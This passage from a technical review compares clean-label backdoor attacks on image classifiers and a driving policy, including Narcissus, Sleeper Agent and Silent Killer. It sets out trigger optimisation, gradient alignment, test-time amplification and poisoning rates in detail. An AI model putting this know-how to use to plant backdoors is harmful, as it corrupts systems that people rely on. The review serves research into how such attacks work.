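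average change = 255 / 10^(PSNR/20)

The noise's ratio of 16.56 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 38 levels, compared with about 23 and 27 levels for the learned triggers. The noise therefore had between two and three times as much energy, measured as the sum of squared changes.

The average change of 38 is so close to the limit of 40 that most pixels must have moved by the full 40 levels. If the noise values had been spread evenly between −40 and 40, the average would have been about 23. Luo and colleagues drew random values and clipped them to the limit, but they don't name the distribution. Clipping would have produced a harsh speckle of light and dark pixels if the values were both positive and negative, or something closer to an even brightening with darker specks if they were all positive. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation well below the limit would look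 different from either, and might be easier or harder to learn.

### A different learned trigger for every image

Luo and colleagues' learned triggers are not universal adversarial perturbations. A generator network takes in an image and produces a perturbation made for that image. Training the generator involves three aims:

- On target-class images, the perturbation should push the model towards the class it considers least likely, which weakens the original features.
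- On images from other classes, it should push the model towards the target class.
- In both cases, the altered image should look similar to the original.

The attacker uses the same generator on training and test images, but the perturbations push gas pumps away from the "gas pump" class in training and push other objects towards it at test time. The altered images share no fixed pixel pattern, only whatever texture or structure the generator tends to produce. The attack's success suggests that the victim can learn this shared style, but the learned trigger differs from noise in several ways at once: where the pixel values come from, whether the pattern is the same on every image, and whether the trigger also weakens the training images.

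Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Luo and colleagues tested their learned triggers on an unpoisoned model:

| Limit per pixel | Success before poisoning | Success after poisoning | Added by poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/255 | 23.5% | 36.1% | 12.6 points |
| 15/255 | 41.6% | 85.5% | 43.9 points |
| 20/255 | 42.9% | 89.3% | 46.4 points |
| 25/255 | 45.7% | 95.5% | 49.8 points |
| 30/255 | 41.4% | 99.0% | 57.6 points |

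Nearly half of the learned trigger's 95.5% success at 25/255 was present before poisoning. Luo and colleagues wanted triggers that work to some extent even without a backdoor. The noise reaches 41.3% at the same strength, but they don't report its success on an unpoisoned model, so poisoning added at most 41.3 points. The learned trigger therefore leads the noise by 54 points in total success, but by at least 8.5 points in the success added by poisoning.

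However, simple subtraction somewhat understates the effect of poisoning on the learned trigger. The trigger already succeeded on 45.7% of images, so poisoning could add at most 54.3 points. It added 49.8, or 92% of the possible gain, and the share at 30/255 is 98%. For the noise, the share is at most 41%. Poisoning therefore seems to have strengthened the learned trigger much more than the noise, although the raw success rates exaggerate the gap.

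Between 15/255 and 30/255, the trigger's success rate barely rises on a clean model but keeps climbing on a poisoned one. Stronger perturbations evidently helped the model learn the link between trigger and target class from the altered images, beyond their direct effect on a clean model. At 10/255, poisoning added little, and the trigger did worse than the noise had at 40/255. In this experiment, optimising the trigger helps only when the perturbation is allowed to be at least moderately strong.

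Data augmentation further narrowed the gap between the noise and the learned trigger. When Luo and colleagues added random rotations, resized crops and flips to the training, the noise's success rate rose from 41.3% to 63.3%, while the learned trigger's fell slightly, from 95.5% to 93.4%, and the square's fell from 15.0% to 10.5%. They attribute this to the robustness of triggers that cover the whole image, since a crop can't remove them. That explains why the noise still worked after augmentation, but not why it worked better. The improvement could be explained by Turner and colleagues' idea that augmented images are harder to classify, so the model relies more on the trigger.

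Rotating and resizing an image also moves every noise pixel, so the model can't have relied only on a precise arrangement of pixels. It may have learned a more general feature of the noise, such as its texture or its effect on brightness. Testing the poisoned model with a new noise pattern drawn from the same distribution would show whether it had.

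## Narcissus: a learned perturbation that strengthens the target class's own features

The learned triggers of Luo and colleagues push target-class images away from their own class during training. In *Narcissus* (preprint 2022, published 2023), Zeng, Pan and colleagues instead used a trigger that makes a picture of a bird look even more like a bird to a trained network. Altering 25 CIFAR-10 images was enough for a success rate of 97%. However, they applied the trigger three times as strongly at test time as in training, so the figure is hard to compare with results for other triggers.

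### Optimising on the target class alone

An attacker typically optimises a universal adversarial perturbation for "bird" on pictures of other things, such as cars and cats, so the pattern has to outweigh the evidence for those classes. Zeng and colleagues optimised theirs only on pictures of birds. The surrogate model already classifies most of these correctly, so the optimisation mainly increases the model's confidence.

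Zeng and colleagues describe the resulting perturbation as a direction that points towards the inside of the target class. Such a direction should depend mostly on what birds have in common, and less on a particular network's boundary between birds and cars. This is consistent with how well the trigger transferred between networks. They tested all nine pairings of three networks as surrogate and victim, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 ranged from 82% to 100%. Using the same network for both didn't always give the best result.

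The attacker also needs no images from the victim's other classes. For the CIFAR-10 attack, Zeng and colleagues first trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, and then briefly on CIFAR-10 birds. The attack succeeded 97.36% of the time after five passes over the birds and 85.88% of the time with none. Zeng and colleagues treat the two datasets' classes as separate, but Tiny-ImageNet includes geese and albatrosses, so the surrogate had trained on birds even without the CIFAR-10 images.

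Fifteen passes gave only 83.80%. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a surrogate that fits the birds too well leaves almost no loss for the trigger to reduce. But the evidence for this is noisy. When they shortened the search for the trigger from 1,000 steps to 150, fifteen passes did better than five (90.51% against 77.17%).

It is less obvious why the victim learns the trigger. Turner and colleagues' attack worked because they made the altered images harder to classify, whereas this trigger should make them easier to classify. If the model still learns it from 25 images, the pattern must be unusually easy to learn. One experiment suggests that optimisation alone doesn't guarantee this. When Zeng and colleagues restricted their search to smooth patterns and altered 400 images, the attack succeeded 90.30% of the time. A smooth trigger from an earlier attack, also optimised, reached 12.71% with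 the same number of images and correct labels. Zeng and colleagues don't say whether the two triggers were equally strong, but the gap is large enough to suggest that what the attacker optimises for matters.

### Results with very few altered images

Zeng and colleagues compared their trigger with a fixed patch, a blended pattern, and Turner and colleagues' patch on adversarially perturbed images. The victim was a ResNet-18, trained with random crops and either flips or rotations, or both. PubFig is a collection of photographs of 83 public figures. These are the success rates in per cent:

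| | CIFAR-10 | PubFig | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images | 25 | 3 | 50 |
| Share of the dataset | 0.05% | 0.024% | 0.05% |
| Share of the target class | 0.5% | about 2% | 10% |
| Fixed patch | 2.60 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Blended pattern | 1.40 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Patch on perturbed images | 3.21 | 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Narcissus | 97.36 | 99.89 | 85.81 |
| Fixed patch, false labels | 88.12 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
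| Blended pattern, false labels | 77.99 | 30.17 | 0.47 |

On all three datasets, the learned trigger with correct labels did better than the hand-chosen triggers with incorrect labels. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

The other clean-label attacks were unlikely to work at these rates. Turner and colleagues needed about 75 images for their perturbed version, and random crops and flips had made their one-corner patch almost useless. Zeng and colleagues found that all three rival attacks exceeded 90% success on CIFAR-10 once they altered 70% of the target class, although accuracy on real birds then fell from 94% to about 85%. The table is therefore good evidence that the Narcissus trigger needs far fewer images than the rival triggers, which can also work when enough images are altered. Zeng and colleagues did not test Barni and colleagues' wave, which Yang and colleagues later compared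 with Narcissus using 20 altered images.

The 97.36% is also the best result from 20 combinations of settings that Zeng and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. The others ranged from 70.63% to 96.04%, so even the worst was much higher than the rival attacks' results.

A more serious gap is that the paper reports no test of the trigger on an unpoisoned model. It does give a clean model's success rate, 0.44% on CIFAR-10, but this looks like it was measured without the trigger. The clean model misclassified 4.4% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model would classify about 0.5% of images from other classes as "bird" with no trigger present. The Tiny-ImageNet figure of 0.13% fits the same calculation. Luo and colleagues' learned triggers often fooled an unpoisoned model, so some of the 97.36% success rate may come from the trigger alone and not from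 the 25 altered images.

Zeng and colleagues report no experiment that replaces the learned perturbation with random noise of the same strength. Their closest test is a camera demonstration with three small square patches: one white, one random and one learned. They pasted each patch at random positions and angles on 50 Tiny-ImageNet training images of bullfrogs, trained a network on each set, and then showed the patches to the camera on a phone screen. Only the learned patch made the network predict "bullfrog". The comparison is fairer than most because the patches were the same size and were added to the same number of images. But the evidence is a video without success rates. They had also optimised the learned patch to withstand rotation and colour changes, and it might have made an unpoisoned network predict "bullfrog" too.

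### Three times stronger at test time

Narcissus changes each pixel by at most 16/255 in the training images and 48/255 at test time. Zeng and colleagues argue that people check test images less carefully than training images, because a deployed system has to respond at once. They list these limits for the attacks they compared:

| Trigger | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 255/255 | 255/255 |
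| Blended pattern | 51/255 | 51/255 |
| Patch on perturbed images | 16/255 | 255/255 |
| Narcissus | 16/255 | 48/255 |

Narcissus is the weakest trigger by this measure, even after amplification, but it can be the strongest by summed squared change. Moving all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by 48 levels gives a total that a solid 3-by-3 patch can't reach, because each of its nine pixels would have to move by 512 levels, about twice the maximum possible.

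Zeng and colleagues write that amplification raised the success rate, but give no figure without it. Lederer, Maimon and Rokach (2023), in *Silent Killer*, reimplemented the attack with a limit of 16/255 in both training and testing. They also tested a universal adversarial perturbation at the same strength, optimised on images of one source class. Both attacks altered 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 10% of the target class. These are the success rates in per cent:

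| Victim network | Narcissus | Universal adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 59.06 | 82.43 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 85.00 | 94.11 |
| VGG11 | 77.56 | 96.30 |

On ResNet18, the unamplified attack succeeded 59% of the time with 500 altered images, while the original reached 97% with 25. Amplification is the most likely reason for the gap, but Lederer and colleagues didn't test an amplified version, and their setup differed in other ways. They measured success on images from a single source class, and their ResNet18 networks classified only about 84% of clean images correctly, compared with 95% in the original. The lower accuracy should have helped the attack, because a network that still makes many mistakes has more loss left to reduce.

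The universal adversarial perturbation won on all three networks, by 9 to 23 points. That doesn't make it the easier pattern to learn. Its optimisation targeted the same class of images that Lederer and colleagues then tested, and a pattern made to push cars towards "bird" may do so on an unpoisoned model as well. The Narcissus trigger had only seen target-class images. (Lederer and colleagues' own attack adds a further step, gradient alignment, to the universal perturbation.)

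### How training strength and test strength interact

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) found that attacks become weaker when the trigger in the test images differs from the one used in training. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network for each of several trigger strengths and tested every network at every strength. Networks trained on a weak trigger usually responded to a stronger one, but those trained on a strong trigger often did not respond to a weaker one.

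For example, when 5% of CIFAR-10 was altered with a sine wave of strength 10, the trained ResNet-18 responded to the wave 66.28% of the time at test strength 10 and 96.51% of the time at test strength 20. A network trained at strength 20 responded 19.77% of the time at test strength 10 and 96.52% of the time at test strength 20. The attacker could therefore halve the training strength with almost no loss in response rate, provided the test images carried the stronger wave.

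Lin and colleagues also blended a cartoon and a noise image into CIFAR-10 pictures, and the comparison between the two changes completely with the strengths chosen. These are some of their success rates in per cent:

| Training blend | Test blend | Cartoon | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.07 | 78.77 | 12.60 |
| 0.07 | 0.30 | 98.95 | 46.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 89.85 | 88.31 |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 99.98 | 98.07 |
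| 0.15 | 0.10 | 55.50 | 67.90 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 96.89 | 98.81 |

Rates of around 10% mean no effect here, apparently because Lin and colleagues counted images that already belonged to the target class. At a training blend of 0.07, the noise appears to have almost no effect, and the cartoon leads by 66 points. At 0.10, the two are nearly equal. At 0.15, the noise is slightly ahead, and its lead grows to 12 points when the test trigger is weaker than the training one. An experiment at a single strength could therefore suggest that the cartoon is easier to learn, that the noise is, or that they are equally easy.

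The noise seems to have a threshold between 0.07 and 0.10, below which the model learns little and test-time amplification helps only partly. Similarly, a small square patch trained at an opacity of 0.2 still reached only 25.89% at full opacity. Amplification can strengthen the response to a pattern the model has already learned, but it has little effect if the model has hardly learned the pattern.

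Lin and colleagues probably used false labels. They altered 5% of each of their smaller datasets, which in their traffic-sign set would be about 1,760 images, more than twice the average class size of about 820. They also did not test any trigger optimised against a surrogate model. Their results may therefore not carry over fully to clean-label attacks. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) describes clean-label ImageNet attacks with two subtle triggers, one that warps the image slightly and one that differs from image to image. Making these triggers stronger had only a mild effect on the success rate. However, amplifying the faint patch of Turner and colleagues made it much more effective under correct labels.

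Amplification also helps faint patterns more than solid patches. A faint pattern over the whole image can be made three or more times as strong, but a solid patch is already at full opacity and can only be enlarged, which may stop it working. Lin and colleagues trained a model on photographs of faces with a flower patch 8 pixels wide. The patch succeeded 99.84% of the time at that width and 37.23% at 12 pixels, where a patch with no effect would score about 28%. They attribute the drop to the small overlap between the two versions of the patch.

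Part of the gap between Narcissus and a solid patch therefore comes from testing Narcissus at three times its training strength, since a solid patch can't be amplified. Zeng and colleagues could also have amplified the blended pattern but didn't, although a stronger blend at test time had greatly helped Chen and colleagues' random pattern. A fairer comparison would test each trigger at several strengths and include at least one test without amplification.

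### COMBAT, and triggers on generated images

Zeng and colleagues optimised their trigger against a surrogate that had not been trained on it. COMBAT, a clean-label attack from 2024, instead alternates between training the surrogate and training a trigger generator. The surrogate trains for a while on images that carry the current triggers, then the generator adjusts its triggers so that this surrogate assigns more images to the target class. The search therefore favours patterns that a network learns from altered training data. In the notation of Khaddaj and colleagues, COMBAT aims to optimise g(k), the response after training on k altered images, whereas Narcissus optimises a proxy for g(0).

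Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, tested both attacks on small datasets enlarged with synthetic images. For every original training image, a diffusion model generated four new ones. Xiang and colleagues altered 20% of the target class each time, first without the synthetic images and then with them. In the enlarged datasets, only synthetic images carried the trigger. These are the success rates in per cent:

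| Dataset | Narcissus, original → enlarged | COMBAT, original → enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 images per class | 6.93 → 6.40 | 10.77 → 8.77 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes | 14.89 → 12.44 | 40.89 → 14.89 |
| CelebA (faces) | 73.20 → 75.20 | 44.77 → 17.31 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 19.53 → 0.26 | 0.31 → 0.89 |
| Cars | 4.89 → 4.64 | 21.36 → 0.88 |
| Pets | 32.44 → 11.15 | 18.08 → 4.40 |
| Average | 25.31 → 18.35 | 22.70 → 7.86 |

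COMBAT lost most of its success wherever it had originally worked. Narcissus remained effective on faces, but its success rate fell sharply on Caltech-101 and Pets. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded less than 7% of the time even on the original images. Xiang and colleagues used Narcissus at half the usual strength, 8/255 in training and 16/255 at test time, and trained the victim model on only 1,000 photographs.

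Xiang and colleagues tested whether a model trained on synthetic images containing a trigger will respond to that trigger on real images. They added the existing triggers after the diffusion model had finished, so the patterns reached the victim intact. The study therefore doesn't show whether a trigger survives being processed by an image generator.

They explain the drop with a theoretical upper limit on the attack's error. One term in that limit is an unpoisoned model's confidence in the target class on target-class images with the trigger. The higher that confidence, the weaker the guarantee that the attack will work. In the ten-class ImageNet set, the confidence rose from 0.33 on original images to 0.45 on synthetic ones. But on Pets it barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.30, and both attacks still lost about two thirds or more of their success.

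Narcissus doesn't fit this explanation well, because its trigger is designed to raise that confidence. Yet it had the highest average success of the six existing attacks that Xiang and colleagues tested, both with and without synthetic images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the error can be low even when its upper limit is high. But an attacker or a defender can't predict from the confidence term alone which trigger a model will learn.

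## Silent Killer: the same patch with and without optimisation

In most of the comparisons so far, the learned trigger also differed from the other triggers in size, strength or position. *Silent Killer*, in which Lederer and colleagues reimplemented Narcissus, comes closer to isolating the effect of optimisation. They ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 with two patches of equal size, one optimised and one not. The optimised patch's success rate was 46 percentage points higher on average, although some of that gain may not come from poisoning.

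### Training images without the trigger

In this attack the trigger appears only on test images. The attacker gives each altered training image its own faint perturbation, chosen by a method called gradient alignment so that training on these images makes the model respond to the trigger. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) introduced the method to poisoning as a way to make a model misclassify one particular photograph.

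Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify cars with a patch on them as birds. A dirty-label attacker would add patched cars labelled "bird" to the training data. A clean-label attacker can instead alter real pictures of birds so that training on them moves the model's parameters in a similar direction.

Write T(x) for a source-class image with the trigger, and xᵢ + δᵢ for an altered image of the target class yₜ. There are two losses, each averaged over its images:

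L_adv(θ) = mean of L(T(x), yₜ; θ)

L_poison(θ) = mean of L(xᵢ + δᵢ, yₜ; θ)

The attacker wants the first loss to be low, but the victim's training only reduces the second, along with the loss on the clean images. The attacker therefore looks for perturbations δᵢ that minimise

A = 1 − (∇L_poison · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_poison‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so A is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. The objective ignores the gradients' lengths because these change too much during training to match throughout.

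A small training step of size α on the altered images changes the attacker's loss by about

−α ‖∇L_poison‖ ‖∇L_adv‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the gradients. If the cosine is positive, the attacker's loss falls even though the victim is only doing ordinary training.

Geiping and colleagues prove a version of this for all of training. If the steps are small enough and the cosine eventually stays above some positive value, the gradient of the attacker's loss shrinks to zero. That doesn't guarantee success, because the gradient can also be zero where the loss is high. The strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned. The attacker aligns them for one trained surrogate, while the victim starts from random parameters and also trains on many clean images. But in Geiping and colleagues' experiment, the average cosine stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data and was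 negative on clean data.

### Sleeper Agent and its unoptimised patch

In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) extended the method from one photograph to all images of a source class that carry a small colourful patch. They took the patch from earlier work and did not optimise it. At 8 by 8 pixels, it covers 6.25% of a CIFAR-10 image, about seven times the area of Turner and colleagues' 3-by-3 patch.

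They also improved the choice and preparation of the training images. They altered the target-class images with the largest gradients, and they periodically retrained the surrogate on the altered images, so that the alignment would suit a model that had learned from them. These are the success rates on ResNet-18 with 500 altered images (10% of the target class) and a perturbation bound of 16/255:

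| Patch position | Image selection | Retraining | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same corner | No | No | 19.25% |
| Random | No | No | 33.95% |
| Random | No | Yes | 59.42% |
| Random | Yes | No | 63.49% |
| Random | Yes | Yes | 85.27% |

The last four rows use the same patch, so the rise from 34% to 85% comes entirely from how the attacker chose and prepared the training images. An unpoisoned model almost never responded to the patch. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) later measured 71% for Sleeper Agent with a patch, but on images of all classes instead of a single source class.

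Souri and colleagues also replaced the colourful patch with random on-off pixels, drawing a new pattern for each of 24 runs. The average success rate was 82.05%, compared with 85.27% for the original patch. Both averages have standard errors of about 6 points, so the experiment shows no clear difference between a hand-chosen patch and a noise patch. However, it could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

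Silent Killer also tested altered images drawn from all ten classes, with their correct labels kept. The attack still succeeded 41.90% of the time with 500 images. Pictures labelled "ship" or "cat" can therefore help teach a model to classify patched cars as birds. An ordinary clean-label trigger has to appear in images with the target label, but gradient alignment only needs images whose gradients help move the model towards the attacker's goal.

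The choice of an unoptimised trigger may matter more when the triggers are real objects. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) used gradient alignment with photographed objects and altered 5% or 10% of the target class, with a bound of 16/255. With sunglasses as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 85–100% of faces across five pairs of people. With a tennis ball photographed beside a cat, it succeeded 5–36% of the time across five target species. The researchers suggest that sunglasses hide features a face classifier needs, while the ball can't outweigh the cat's own features. The two tests used different datasets and networks, so the objects may not explain all of the difference in success rates.

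### Optimising the patch

Lederer and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent's patch with one they optimised on a surrogate network, starting from random pixels. They optimised the patch to make the surrogate classify source-class images carrying it as the target class. For both patches, they prepared the training images by gradient alignment, without retraining the surrogate.

The comparison held the patch size, the number of altered images (500) and the 24 source-target pairs equal. It also used the same trained surrogates for both patches. These are the success rates in per cent:

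| Network | Unoptimised patch | Optimised patch | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 57.42 | 95.92 | 38.50 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 15.00 | 41.68 | 26.68 |
| VGG11 | 25.25 | 97.35 | 72.10 |
| Average | 32.56 | 78.32 | 45.76 |

The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since even the smallest, on MobileNet-V2, is more than four times its standard error if the 24 pairs are independent. A faulty reimplementation probably didn't cause the gain on ResNet18 either, because the unoptimised result there is close to the 63.49% that Souri and colleagues measured without retraining.

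However, the altered training images differed because the attacker aligns them with a particular trigger. Changing the patch therefore changes both the test images and what the model learns from the training images, and the experiment measures the combined effect.

A model can clearly learn to respond to an unoptimised patch if the attacker prepares the training images well, and this can work about as well as optimising the patch. With retraining and an unoptimised patch, Souri and colleagues reached 78.84% on ResNet-18, 75.96% on MobileNetV2 and 86.60% on VGG11. Their average of 80.47% is slightly higher than the optimised patch's 78.32% without retraining, and their MobileNetV2 result is 34 points higher. The two groups' victim networks differed in accuracy, so small differences in these results are weak evidence that either method is better.

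### How much does the trigger achieve without poisoning?

Lederer and colleagues also optimised a perturbation of the whole image, with a bound of 16/255. They tested it on networks trained on clean data as well. The table compares this baseline with two ways of poisoning 500 images: adding the trigger to them directly, as in the comparison with Narcissus, or preparing them by gradient alignment. The success rates are in per cent:

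| Network | No poisoning | Trigger added directly | Gradient alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 46.07 | 82.43 | 90.65 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 55.84 | 94.11 | 98.51 |
| VGG11 | 74.47 | 96.30 | 98.52 |
| Average | 58.79 | 90.95 | 95.89 |

The first column comes from an earlier version of the paper. That version's results with gradient alignment are within one point of the later results shown here.

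On average, the perturbation succeeded on 59% of images without any poisoning. Adding it directly to the training images raised success by 32 points, and gradient alignment added another 4.95. Less than 40% of the final success rate therefore came from poisoning. The gain from alignment looks small partly because the attack was already failing on only 9% of images on average. Alignment cut that to 4%, and on MNIST it raised success by 18.31 points.

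Lederer and colleagues describe the attack as successful with as few as 50 altered images, or 1% of the target class, but the trigger already works on about half to three quarters of test images when no training images are altered.

Silent Killer doesn't report how often the optimised patch succeeds without poisoning, which leaves a gap in its main comparison. The unoptimised patch does almost nothing without poisoning, so nearly all of its success is due to the poisoned images. If the optimised patch succeeded on 39% of images on an unpoisoned ResNet18, 27% on MobileNet-V2 and 72% on VGG11, poisoning would have added the same number of points to both patches, and the whole 45.76-point gain would come from the optimised patch's direct effect on the networks. These rates are plausible because the whole-image perturbation exceeded all three.

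Even in that case, poisoning would have eliminated a larger share of failures with the optimised patch. On VGG11, that patch would have failed on 28% of images before poisoning, and poisoning would have eliminated over 25 of those 28 percentage points. With the unoptimised patch, it eliminated over 25 points out of nearly 100. Testing the optimised patch on clean networks would show how much of its advantage is independent of poisoning.

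### Random noise at the same strength

Lederer and colleagues did not replace the learned perturbation with noise, but Yu and colleagues made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. They used the same perturbation on every altered image, changed 500 images of the target class, and applied the trigger at the same strength in training and testing. They used a ResNet18 and no gradient alignment.

With triggers limited to 16/255, random noise succeeded 12% of the time and a universal adversarial perturbation 51%. Silent Killer counted target-class images too, so the noise's 12% is barely above the 10% expected from a trigger with no effect. But doubling the noise's limit to 32/255 raised its success rate to 99%.

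Optimisation made a large difference at 16/255, but noise could also work very well if it was strong enough. This fits the strength threshold that Lin and colleagues found for noise, though their experiments probably used false labels. The triggers' effect on unpoisoned networks is uncertain. Yu and colleagues report that the stronger noise raised an unpoisoned network's average loss from 2.40 to 6.28, so it disrupted predictions badly, but they don't say how many of the resulting errors fell into the target class.

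The 51% for the universal perturbation is well below the 82% that Lederer and colleagues measured on ResNet18 without alignment, probably because their perturbations had to work on only one source class.

### Why the ranking changes between networks

On ResNet18, the optimised patch scored 95.92% and the whole-image perturbation scored 90.65%. The two were almost equal on VGG11, but the perturbation scored 57 points higher on MobileNet-V2.

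Lederer and colleagues investigated the weak result on MobileNet-V2 and found that poisoning succeeded most where the trigger already worked well on the clean surrogate. They conclude that optimising the patch differently might work better on this network. This is plausible, since the whole-image perturbation worked on 98.51% of images there and Sleeper Agent's unoptimised patch, with better preparation, worked on about 76%. MobileNet-V2 is therefore not generally resistant to patches or gradient alignment.

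The correlation has two possible explanations, though. A trigger that works on the clean surrogate probably also works on other clean networks, which raises its success rate even without poisoning. Altered images may also strengthen a response more easily when the network already has it. Separating these effects would require correlating the surrogate result with the increase in success rate from poisoning, instead of with the total success rate.

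The learned trigger's success also depends on which network the attacker uses as a surrogate. When Lederer and colleagues computed the whole-image perturbation and the altered images on ResNet18, the attack succeeded 90.92% of the time on MobileNet-V2 and 81.60% on VGG11. Sleeper Agent's patch, with images prepared on one ResNet-18, reached 29.10% and 31.96% on the same two networks. From MobileNet-V2 to ResNet18, the learned perturbation succeeded 32.44% of the time, less than the 46.07% that a perturbation optimised on ResNet18 itself had reached with no poisoning.

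### Pairs of classes that resist the attack

Some pairs of classes are much harder to attack than others. On MNIST, the attack made the model classify a "3" as a "1" only 24.65% of the time, and a "0" as a "4" 26.53% of the time. Lederer and colleagues suggest that some classes have features that a model learns very easily, so it relies little on the features the attacker adds.

Another possible explanation is that the trigger is weak for these pairs. A limited perturbation can't easily hide the curves of a "3", so it may have little effect on an unpoisoned model, which would leave little for training on the altered images to strengthen. Success rates on unpoisoned models for each pair would help distinguish the two explanations.

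On CIFAR-10, poisoning removed most of the differences between pairs. The standard deviation of the whole-image perturbation's success rate was about 20 points on clean networks and between 2 and 6 points after poisoning.

Features of the target class can also help the attacker. Dao and colleagues found that, for one pair of faces, sunglasses made a model trained without altered images choose the target person 26.21% of the time. They think the target person's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses. When they removed the training photographs that most resembled the trigger, the success rate fell sharply.

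## A red patch against a Gaussian noise patch in a driving policy

Few of the experiments so far compared a fixed patch with a noise patch of the same size, and in Zhao and colleagues' video tests both patches failed. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues put a red patch and a Gaussian noise patch in the same corner of the image, and both worked. The red patch made a driving policy accelerate on 96% of frames and the noise patch on 80%. The noise was much fainter than the red, so its randomness may not explain the gap.

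### Driving as image classification

A policy is a function that chooses an agent's actions. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to imitate recorded demonstrations, which are pairs (s, a) of what the demonstrator saw and the action it then took. The policy gives each action a probability, and training typically minimises the cross-entropy loss. When s is an image and there are only a few possible actions, this is ordinary image classification with the action as the label.

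Kalra and colleagues used a simple racing game. According to the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing* page, the player sees the track from above in a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels. The player has five actions: steer left, steer right, accelerate ("gas"), brake and do nothing. A trained reinforcement-learning agent supplied the demonstrations. Kalra and colleagues added a 3-by-3 patch to some of the frames in which the agent had pressed gas and left the recorded action unchanged, so the attack is clean-label, with "gas" as the target class. The patch covers 0.1% of the image, about a ninth of the share that Turner and colleagues' patch covers on CIFAR-10.

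The image determines the correct label less fully in driving than in photo classification. On a straight road, a driver may press gas in one frame and do nothing in the next, although the two look almost the same. The policy can't predict such choices from the road, so some loss remains that learning the trigger can reduce. This may be why a plain patch works so well in the driving game, while Turner and colleagues' plain patch rarely worked even when they added it to a quarter of a class's training images. Kalra and colleagues did not test this explanation.

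### The results at a low poisoning rate

Kalra and colleagues altered 5% of the gas frames, or 2.31% of the dataset, which implies that about 46% of all frames were gas frames. They then measured how often the policy chose gas on triggered frames. The results are averages over ten training runs:

| Patch | Policy chose gas | Gain over no patch | Average game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.80% | – | 841 |
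| Red | 96.45% | 65.65 points | 839 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.35% | 49.55 points | 837 |

The policy often chooses gas even without the trigger, so the gains are more informative than the raw rates. The red patch achieved 95% of the largest possible gain and the noise patch 72%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The standard errors are printed as 0.001 and 0.013, presumably fractions, which would make them 0.1 and 1.3 percentage points.

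Kalra and colleagues give a single baseline for both patches and don't say whether the frames used to measure it contained a patch. Such a small patch probably has little effect on an unpoisoned policy, but they could easily have measured that effect.

Without the trigger, the poisoned policies drove about as well as the unpoisoned one. Kalra and colleagues also inserted the trigger into 100 frames of a drive. Inserting it at random moments lowered the average score only slightly, from 833 to 795 with the red patch and from 858 to 842 with the noise patch. When they instead chose moments at which the policy was almost certain to take a particular action other than gas, the score fell to 577 with the noise patch and to −4,732 with the red patch.

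The red patch clearly did more damage, but the last figure exaggerates how much more. The game deducts 0.1 points per frame and 100 points for leaving the playing field, so an average of −4,732 requires drives averaging more than 46,000 frames. The Farama Foundation's example of a completed lap takes 732 frames. Some of the failed drives must have kept losing points long after the car had stopped making progress.

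### More altered frames and larger patches

The noise patch gave near-perfect control when Kalra and colleagues altered 20–25% of the gas frames, or about 9–12% of the dataset. The red patch needed only 5% of the gas frames. The policy therefore needed at least four times as many altered examples to learn the noise patch in this game.

With the red patch, the game score held up until 70–80% of the gas frames were altered, then collapsed at 100%. Kalra and colleagues suggest that training becomes unstable, or that the policy becomes biased towards gas. At 100%, a bias against gas seems more likely, because every gas frame carries the patch and the policy can learn not to accelerate without it. Turner and colleagues saw the same effect when they altered a whole CIFAR-10 class.

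Kalra and colleagues also varied the patch width from 1 to 96 pixels. With 5% of the gas frames altered, the red patch's control rate stopped rising at a width of about 5 pixels. The noise patch's control rate followed a similar curve but was lower and more variable. With 20% altered, both rates levelled off at 5 to 10 pixels, and the noise patch's rate exceeded 90%.

The largest sizes say little about learnability. At 96 by 96 pixels, the patch replaces the whole frame, so all the altered frames are the same image. Any policy that fits its training data should choose gas on that image, whatever the pattern. (Faint noise over the whole image, which Yang and colleagues tested, is a different case because the picture remains visible underneath.)

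From these tests, Kalra and colleagues conclude that the share of altered frames may matter more than the size of the patch. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, reached the opposite conclusion for image classifiers trained with false labels. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the images altered, widening the patch from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the success rate on a ResNet from 40% to over 90%. Their networks were pretrained and most layers were frozen, so they could learn few new filters for a small patch. All the layers of Kalra and colleagues' policy could change during training, which may be why patches 5 pixels wide were enough.

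### Randomness or contrast?

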